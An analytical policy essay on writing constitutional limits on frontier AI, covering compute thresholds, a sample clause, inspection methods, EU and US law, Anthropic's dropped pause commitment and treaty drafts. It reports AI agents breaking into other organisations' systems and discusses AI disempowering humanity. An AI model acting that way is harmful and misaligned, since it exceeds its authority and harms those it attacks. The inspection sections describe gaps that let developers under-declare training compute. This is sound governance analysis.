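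*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and it would be illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The bill might therefore cover products already on sale.

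The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

Unlike the Swiss halts, the pause has no fixed end date, so an administration could shorten or prolong it by writing the rules quickly or slowly. Sanders called the ban on superintelligence permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo but also much harder to pass. Even the bill's support in Congress was unclear when Sanders announced it.

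### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act shows that legislators can quickly change a limit set in ordinary law, even before it takes effect. The Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

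The European Commission had proposed the delay only eight months earlier, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It passed with a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, whereas moving a deadline written into the EU's treaties would have required all 27 member states to agree. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so the easier procedure let legislators tighten the Act as well as loosen it.

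The AI Act generally requires developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute to assess and reduce the most serious risks, but it does not forbid anyone to build a frontier model.

The EU's AI Act may also block national bans. According to its preamble, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. A Greek constitutional ban on training very large models would therefore probably conflict with EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice holds that EU law overrides even national constitutions. Austria's ban on nuclear power avoids this conflict because the EU treaties let each country choose its energy sources.

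## What a constitutional limit on frontier AI would have to specify

The AI proposals so far either don't restrict the development of frontier models or restrict it only through ordinary law. Greece's Article 5B states a purpose, Ohio's cap applies to buildings, and a later Congress could repeal the superintelligence bill by simple majority. A constitutional limit on the models themselves would need tighter wording, and the older bans show where loose wording fails.

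### A sample clause

The article below is an illustration, not a recommendation. It assumes a country with a parliament and a constitutional court, and the number in paragraph 2 is a placeholder.

> *Illustration only*
>
> 1. To keep artificial intelligence under human control, nobody may train an AI model in this country, or offer one here, if its training takes more than the permitted number of arithmetic operations. The ban applies to training that begins after this article takes effect.
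> 2. The permitted number is 10^26. The count includes every operation used to set or adjust the model, to train any earlier model it was built from, and to generate data for its training. Parliament may lower the number by ordinary law. Only an amendment under paragraph 7 may raise it.
> 3. Parliament may exempt a single named training run if two thirds of all its members vote to do so and it publishes its reasons. An exemption lasts at most one year and cannot justify any other run.
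> 4. The Constitutional Court decides what this article means. It may use the purpose in paragraph 1 to settle unclear words, but not to excuse a breach.
> 5. Courts apply this article without any further law. Any voter may bring a case, even if the breach has not harmed them.
> 6. Every fifth year, voters decide whether to keep this article. It stays in force unless a majority of the votes cast are against it.
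> 7. Between those votes, parliament may change this article, including this paragraph, only with the votes of two thirds of all its members and a majority in a referendum on that question alone. No other provision and no treaty may create an exception to it.
> 8. An independent inspectorate may enter any site that can draw more than one megawatt for computing, and examine its chips, electricity records and training records. Parliament must fund it adequately.

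### Ability, computation or electricity

In Ecuador, officials could weaken the ban on genetically modified seeds by classifying gene-edited seeds as something else. A ban on "frontier AI" or "superintelligence" could be weakened the same way, since a developer can describe a new model as an update or a research tool. Paragraph 1 therefore depends on a countable quantity, whatever the developer calls the product.

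Drafters have three obvious things to measure.

| Ban by | Existing example | When it can be measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The superintelligence bill in Congress | After training, by testing | The model already exists when the argument about the tests begins |
| Training compute | The EU's AI Act, which uses it to trigger duties, not a ban | Estimated before training, checked afterwards | The same amount produces a more able model each year |
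| Electrical power | Ohio's proposed cap of 25 megawatts | Before construction | Covers data centres that have nothing to do with AI |

People worry about what AI can do, so a ban based on ability would not need updating as training became more efficient. But a court would have to decide whether a system matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", the wording in Sanders and Casar, and developers would commission tests that showed it did not. Ohio's definition is instead too broad. According to Dayton Daily News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*, it covers any facility above the limit used mainly for "digital information services", which would include a site that only stored films.

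Training compute is a practical but imperfect measure for deciding which AI models a limit covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, favours it because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it without seeing the company's secrets. It also tracks cost, so the rules fall on the richest developers. Compute predicts fairly well how accurately a language model guesses the next word, but it is a poor guide to how the model will do on any single task. This is a bigger problem for a ban than for a duty to report, because a ban would stop some harmless large models and miss a small one that was good at something dangerous.

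What counts toward the limit matters as much as the number. Developers once used nearly all their compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on later stages, and models now also produce training data for other models. Erben and colleagues would count everything that contributes to a model's parameters (the numbers it learns) unless a rule excludes it, and warn that each definition encourages designs that comply on paper. The sample clause goes further and counts the operations that generate training data. It does not count the operations used to train the model that generated the data, since almost any new model learns partly from text that older ones wrote. That leaves a gap, because a developer could train a small model on the answers of a large one made abroad.

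The limit also includes the words "or offer one here" because a ban on training alone would let a company train its models abroad and sell them at home. Similarly, Austria bans nuclear power stations but buys electricity from reactors across the border.

### What a 25-megawatt site can train

Ohio's threshold seems low compared with the largest AI data centres, which draw hundreds of megawatts. What it would permit can be estimated for a site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which began to reach data centres in large numbers in 2025. A rack of 72 chips draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip once cooling and other equipment are included. Each chip can perform up to 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Training runs reach perhaps 40% of that peak; Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model.

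| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 kW ÷ 2 kW | 12,500 |
| Peak speed of the site | 12,500 × 2.5 × 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^19 operations a second |
| Speed achieved | 40% of the peak | 1.25 × 10^19 operations a second |
| Seconds in 90 days | 90 × 86,400 | 7.8 million |
| Total | 1.25 × 10^19 × 7.8 million | 9.7 × 10^25 operations |

The EU presumes that a model is among the most capable once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A 25-megawatt site would pass that mark in a little over nine days, and in 90 days it would come just short of the 10^26 in the sample clause. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3 exceeded 10^26 in 2025. Ohio's cap would rule out the biggest sites but not very capable models.

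The result could easily be off by a factor of two, because the same chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would bring the total to 1.9 × 10^26. A legal definition would have to fix the number format or accept that developers can change the count by choosing a different one. A cap on each data centre would also fail to cap the model, because one training run can use several sites, as Google's did for its first Gemini Ultra model.

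### How a fixed number loosens

Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed compute limit loosens over time. According to a 2024 estimate for language models, the compute needed halves about every eight months, which is a little less than a threefold reduction each year. If the reduction were exactly threefold and the constitution fixed the limit at 10^26 operations, then after five years a developer within the limit could build a model that would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start, or about 2.4 × 10^28 operations. The multiple would be 32 if the yearly reduction were twofold and 1,024 if it were fourfold.

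Nobody knows the factor well. Erben and colleagues note that measuring it at the frontier is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. But even the lowest of these figures would make a fixed number badly out of date within one parliamentary term.

A cap on electricity would loosen even faster, because chips also improve. If chips perform about 40% more operations per unit of energy each year, the same site can perform 5.4 times as many operations after five years. Multiplied by 243, that makes the power cap about 1,300 times looser.

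Meanwhile, the limit would become harder to keep. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued abroad for five years, foreign developers would be using 1,000 to 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, while domestic developers would still be limited to 10^26. Companies would have more reason each year to want the clause repealed, even as it protected people less.

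Lowering the limit to hold ability steady would make it harder to enforce. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, after five years it would be 10^26 ÷ 243, or about 4 × 10^23 operations. That is close to what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-3 in 2020. A single rack of 72 Blackwell chips, running at 40% of its peak, could do that much computation in about 66 days. A limit that binds a handful of companies today would then apply to universities and small firms, and inspectors would have to find equipment the size of a wardrobe.

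### Who may change the number

The EU put its threshold in an ordinary law and gave the Commission the power to change it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts by itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, objects. Article 97 of the *EU AI Act* grants this power for five years from August 2024 and extends it automatically unless either body objects. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, so a wrong number does less damage than it would in a ban.

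As of 27 July 2026, the Commission had not used its power to change the figure, which remained 10^25. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*).

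Erben and colleagues would raise the training-compute threshold to 10^26. They want to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, since regulators can examine only a limited number. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size, and reviewing it at fixed intervals. They leaned towards continuous assessment by an expert body, though they also suggested two reviews a year.

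A ban's limit should not be tied to the largest known training run, because it would then rise with the very thing it was supposed to stop. An expert body setting the limit would face the same pressure as the European Commission, which has mostly been pressure to raise the threshold. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the EU AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, which companies can tolerate more easily when the consequence is paperwork than when it is closure.

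American Prohibition shows the risk of letting ordinary law set the limit, since Congress could legalise weak beer by simple majority while the constitutional ban was still in force. Paragraph 2 lets parliament lower the limit by ordinary law but requires a constitutional amendment to raise it. If training methods improve, a simple majority can lower the limit to match. But a parliament hostile to AI could lower it to almost nothing, and undoing that would take a referendum. A drafter worried about this could add a floor.

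### Exceptions, judges and plaintiffs

The Philippine constitution lets the government depart from its nuclear policy in the national interest without announcing or explaining the decision. Paragraph 3 instead follows Ecuador's model in requiring a reasoned decision and a vote, and adds a supermajority requirement, which Ecuador's model lacks. It also limits each permission to one named run, because the Philippine government later justified new American facilities as details of an agreement the Senate had already approved.

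Governments would most likely want a secret exception for defence, which the sample clause does not allow. A country unwilling to accept that restriction would do better to state a military exception openly, with its own limits, than to rely on stretching a vague phrase.

A constitutional limit on frontier AI would not cover a model's initial training if it copied the AI Act's exemption for research. According to the draft text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) annotated, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. That suits a law about products, but initial training all happens before then.

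Japan's governments turned a ban on armed forces into permission for "minimum" ones partly because the Supreme Court left the question to them. Paragraph 4 therefore gives judges the final decision. It also limits how they can use the stated purpose, since a company would otherwise argue that its model was under perfect human control and so outside the ban. A fixed number also helps, because the minimum force Japan needed could grow with its neighbours' weapons, whereas 10^26 does not depend on what a rival country does. But a government can still appoint the judges, as Hungary, Honduras and Belarus showed, and nothing in the clause prevents that.

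Paragraph 5 lets any voter sue because the Japanese citizens who sued over the Baghdad flights lost for lack of a personal injury, even though the judges found a violation. Nobody could show a personal injury from a training run in a distant data centre either. This rule will bring some baseless suits and perhaps a few from competitors. A more serious difficulty is that an outsider would rarely know enough to start a case, so the court would need the inspectorate's records.

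### Review date and amendment rule

The Swiss halt on nuclear plants expired in 2000, almost three years before voters decided on a renewal. Paragraph 6 keeps the ban in force unless voters end it, so a late vote or parliamentary neglect does not lift it. The five-year interval is a guess, but the arithmetic above suggests that a much longer one would leave voters judging a limit whose meaning had changed since they adopted it.

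A regular vote by simple majority is also the easiest way to remove the clause. Palau's nuclear ban ended through a procedure that its drafters had made easier to use than the exception clause. Here the easier procedure is deliberate and happens on a known date. It also leaves the decision to voters, and a government can't pressure all of them at once by furloughing them. Large AI companies could still outspend the ban's supporters every five years. Drafters who worried more about that than about a rule that is hard to change could require two consecutive votes against the ban to remove it.

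Between reviews, the limit can be changed only through paragraph 7. That paragraph also protects itself, with the phrase "including this paragraph", because Portugal's parliament removed collective ownership from its list of protected principles before selling off state companies. The country would almost certainly add the clause by amendment, so a later amendment of the same rank could arguably override those words. Writing the special majority into the constitution's general article on amendment as well would be safer, because the two rules could not then conflict.

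### What inspectors can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors can count its chips, read its electricity meters and track its deliveries, but they cannot tell from the outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Erben and colleagues separate the job of checking declared training runs from that of finding undeclared ones. For a declared run, an inspector can estimate the compute in two ways and compare them. One is the method in the table above, which multiplies chips, time and speed. The other uses the model's design. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to adjust itself. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6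 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

A more detailed version of the same calculation, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Estimates from the chips and from the model's design are also similar when the developer discloses the necessary details. If inspectors have to guess some inputs, the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so a company that trained at 1.5 × 10^26 and declared 9 × 10^25 might escape notice.

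The records have limits too. Chip measurements do not separate two jobs running on the same chip at once, so a developer could attribute part of a training run to customer traffic. In a run on 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and complete logs would be unmanageable. Erben and colleagues would accept averages instead and ask developers to report both estimates.

Finding an undeclared run is harder. Inspectors could keep a register of large clusters, require cloud companies to identify big customers, protect whistleblowers, and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But according to the study, comprehensive checks are probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements, and the AI Act gives regulators no clear right to the cloud companies' data.

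Power draw is more useful as a trigger for inspection than as the legal limit. A one-megawatt site holds about 500 Blackwell chips and, at 40% of peak speed, would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations. Paragraph 8 can therefore exclude smaller sites for now, unless someone links many of them. If parliament lowered the limit to 4 × 10^23, a single rack drawing well under a megawatt could reach it, so the clause would also need a lower inspection trigger.

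No inspectorate can control the spread of finished models or better training methods. A model is a file that someone can copy, and methods spread through papers and through employees who change jobs. A constitutional clause could still limit new training, but it could not recall models or methods that have already spread.

Paragraph 8 puts the duty to fund inspections in the constitution because New York and other states stopped enforcing Prohibition by repealing their own laws. A judge can declare that parliament has neglected this duty, but cannot easily decide how much money inspections get.

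### The sample clause in the United States

Under Article V of the US Constitution, a federal version of the clause would need the same majorities as the repeal of Prohibition. Two thirds of each house of Congress would have to propose it, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, would have to ratify it. Two thirds of the state legislatures can also call a convention to propose an amendment instead of Congress. The last amendment ratified within even a few decades of its proposal lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971.

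Repeal would need the same majorities, so paragraph 7 would be unnecessary. The delay before the amendment took effect would be a bigger problem. The Eighteenth Amendment took effect 25 months after Congress proposed it, and a compute limit that loosens by a factor of three a year would loosen almost tenfold in that time, so the amendment would have to let Congress lower the limit.

A limit in an ordinary statute or a state constitution would also have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, two researchers at AI safety organisations, think a court would treat the parts of an AI project differently. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write and discuss them. A model's weights, its learned parameters, probably are not, because they are instructions to a machine that no human reads. The nearest precedent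 is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which an academic challenged export controls on encryption software. The ruling, which does not bind other courts, treated source code that people could read as speech but did not extend this to code that only computers read.

Mark and Scher consider a limit on compute one of the legally safer ways to restrict AI, because hardware falls outside the First Amendment. A ban on publishing AI research would be far riskier because it would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, and the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Requiring a licence to release a model would stand a better chance if the procedure were fair. Mark and Scher also warn that courts will expect Congress to give an agency clear authority for decisions this large, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Both points count against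 letting a regulator set the compute limit without explicit authority in the law.

Courts have only begun to test these ideas. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The judge found that Elon Musk's company xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026). The case is now before an appeals court, where a free-speech group at Columbia University supports the law, arguing that the public needs the information (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

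A federal amendment would have the same rank as the First Amendment, but it would need to say how the two fit together. Rhode Island defended a ban on advertising liquor prices by citing the states' power over alcohol under the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the Twenty-first Amendment did not weaken the First Amendment's protection of speech.

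The larger threat to a state constitutional limit is a federal law that overrides it. The White House argued in its March 2026 framework that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). No statute has followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override state AI laws without one. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president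 nor the commission has the power to displace them.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state cap on training compute might survive because it falls outside these areas, although a company could still argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole. On 19 November Trahan proposed a version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Its chances in the House improve when Democrats take control in January 2027, but it would still need the Senate and the president.

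Under pressure from lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on giving notice. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. If the original rules had been in the state constitution, legislators could not have rewritten them without voter approval.

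## Arguments for and against entrenching AI limits

Colorado's legislators could rewrite their AI law in 2026 because it was an ordinary statute. Political theorists have long debated, mostly in contexts unrelated to AI, whether a country should take that freedom away from its legislators.

### Self-binding and its critics

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1979 to explain how people guard against choices they expect to regret, and many writers have since applied it to constitutions.

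The obvious objection to entrenching limits is that later citizens never agreed to them. Holmes (1988) replies in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* that constitutional rules mostly enable people to govern themselves. If a country has already settled who votes and who counts the votes, a new generation can make decisions without first arguing about how to make them.

Thomas Jefferson had argued the opposite in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after 19 years, when most adults alive at its adoption would be dead. Madison replied that each generation inherits benefits as well as burdens, and that regular expiry would make government unstable.

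The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses knows what he wants and fears only a passing madness, whereas citizens who disagree about a constitutional question all have reasons for their views. Waldron imagines a woman, Bridget, who settles on one religious faith, locks up her books about the others and gives a friend the key. If her doubts return and she asks for the key, a friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument Bridget is having with herself. Waldron adds that a vote does not make its result democratic, since people could vote to give up democracy. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, defends self-binding theories against this last criticism.

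Elster also came to doubt the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

The older technology bans mostly fit Elster's later view that constitutional limits tend to bind others rather than the people who write them. Austria's parties did bind themselves, but they gave up nothing they wanted. Mexico's vaping amendment was aimed at judges. A limit on frontier AI would mainly bind a few companies and any later government that wanted what they were building.

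In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. Judges who enforced a compute limit against a new majority would likewise have to choose between the majority that adopted the limit and the one that wants to lift it, and they could not check whether the danger it was meant to prevent was real.

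### Temptation and irreversible mistakes

Holmes's defence does not fit most technology bans, because a ban on nuclear power, for example, does nothing to help later voters govern themselves. It may fit a ban on superintelligence better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the most serious risk is AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. It notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%.

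If people can lose control of AI, a limit on it protects later generations' ability to decide anything, which is close to what Holmes defends. Jefferson's objection to binding later generations would then also support the limit, since a generation that lost control of AI would bind its successors more tightly than any constitutional clause could. Neither writer had AI in mind, and the argument is only as strong as the estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to protect a limit on AI more strongly than Austria protected its ban on reactors.

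The temptation to break a limit is easier to show. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). The military temptation is at least as strong as the economic one. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Any government that learns this about its own networks will also consider what such a model could do to its rivals' networks.

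Self-binding suits temptations that a government can foresee. But Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a decision made calmly to prevent later ones made in passion. An AI clause could easily be the reverse, because its best chance of passing would be just after a frightening accident, much as Chernobyl helped the Swiss halt on nuclear plants to pass. A review date offers some protection against a clause adopted in alarm.

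### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI companies have already tried to bind themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

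On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops the pause. The new version keeps the existing safeguards but turns stronger ones, such as protecting models from theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return the company promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its own list of versions.

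Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy had distorted the company's risk assessments. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high level, because doing so could have triggered a pause.

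Anthropic could always revise its old promise, and from the second version on, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same level without equivalent ones. Many people had still taken the promise as binding. One commenter on the forum post of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any lab's promises.

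Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself. A company can release itself from its own policies in the same way, but a government usually needs votes from its opponents to lift a constitutional ban. This difference is good evidence that limits on AI need an outside check on their removal.

Anthropic's case is also evidence against entrenching limits in only one country. The pressure on Anthropic came from competitors, and a country with a constitutional ban would feel similar pressure from other countries. Williams and Freund, who doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. Martin makes the same point about constitutions, arguing of Japan's Article 9 that when a state doesn't follow one provision, respect for the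 rest weakens.

### Rigid rules in a fast-moving field

Karnofsky's post also contains the most detailed case against rigid AI commitments, though it concerns company policy rather than law. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. A fixed commitment helps if its drafters foresaw the future correctly, but otherwise it keeps people working on the wrong problem. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting its models from theft led it to neglect routine security.

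A constitutional ban on models with "dangerous biological capabilities" can fail because its definition depends on evidence that may be inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under such a ban, a court would have had to rule on that evidence, while more powerful models arrived before the studies ended.

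*Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who cited the Book of Daniel and admired the Persians because even their kings could not repeal an established law. In that book, officials persuade King Darius to sign such a law to trap Daniel, and Darius then has to throw him to the lions despite wanting to save him.

Drafters can reduce the danger by banning a measurable quantity, letting ordinary law tighten the limit, and holding a regular vote. However, Scher and colleagues warn that other methods might need far less computation than today's, and that the transformer, the design behind current language models, produced about two years' worth of progress at once. A constitutional compute limit could therefore keep reassuring people while the danger moved to methods it did not cover. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well, but that would be much harder to entrench in a country that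 protects free expression.

A limit would also deprive people of benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their halt would forgo useful capabilities, and they would be willing to keep it for decades. If a more capable general model would have led to a cancer treatment ten years sooner, the deaths of patients in the meantime would also be irreversible. The proposal would keep existing models in use and allow specialised ones, for purposes such as self-driving cars, which would reduce these losses but not eliminate them. The rest of the dispute is about how likely AI is to cause extinction. A one-in-ten chance would outweigh almost any delay in medicine, while a one-in-a-million chance might not.

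Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the premise that restricting AI is safer. He says the way to avoid the risks is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it" (Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*). Scher and colleagues answer that widespread access would not guarantee a defence, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker.

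### Locking in present views

An entrenched limit could also lock in the opinions of the 2020s. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that human-level AI could make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, because AI systems could enforce those goals without ageing or changing their views.

The older bans loosened partly because the people enforcing them could relax or reinterpret them. New York's legislature ended state prosecution of alcohol suppliers, and Japanese officials reinterpreted the existing text. If governments hand inspection and judging to AI systems, an entrenched rule on any subject could lose that flexibility. This is a weak objection to a limit on frontier AI, however, because the limit would hold back the systems that could make lock-in complete.

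The more immediate danger is that a government could misuse the powers it would gain from tracking chips, monitoring training runs and keeping lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Their comparison holds only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon. Otherwise, a country would accept the surveillance without preventing any such concentration of power. Limiting inspectors to large computing sites would reduce the surveillance.

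### When development moves abroad

Austria buys electricity from its neighbours' reactors, and a country that banned frontier training could likewise use models made elsewhere. But foreign models could harm that country more easily than foreign reactors could harm Austria. The reactors mostly affect Austria if one has an accident, whereas AI agents can attack over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. A ban on selling models at home would not stop such an attack.

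Even the country with the most developers could achieve little alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China would gain more time, but without worldwide enforcement the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to get responsible developers to slow down when others won't.

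Some national clauses could still be useful. A large market has leverage, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to that month's UN debates, urges every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Some smaller countries control equipment that everybody needs. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips and that one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines needed to print them. A Dutch limit on exporting those machines would affect developers around the world, while a Dutch limit on training would have little effect. Miotti does not propose a constitutional limit on exports. Such a limit would be an extreme use of one country's position and would push China to build its own machines faster.

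### Treaty proposals for superintelligence

A treaty is the obvious answer to developers relocating to avoid a national ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that draws on the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is more detailed. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban's limit is a hundredth of the placeholder in the sample clause, and training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that limit. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them running at 40% of peak speed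 would take about five years to reach the ban's limit. They would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days, so inspectors would still have to rely partly on honest reporting for runs between the two thresholds.

A council that started with only the United States and China would run the agreement and could change the thresholds. It could lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving control problems and had reached a consensus on methods for superintelligence. Countries that broke the rules or stayed out would face sanctions and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects.

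The bill by Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide. On 8 September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban it, and more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and use the country's G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. The government replied that the bill was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

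Governments have so far agreed on much less. On 21 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president. They want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026), but accepting American inspectors in its data centres would go much further. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and leading companies pledged to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents.

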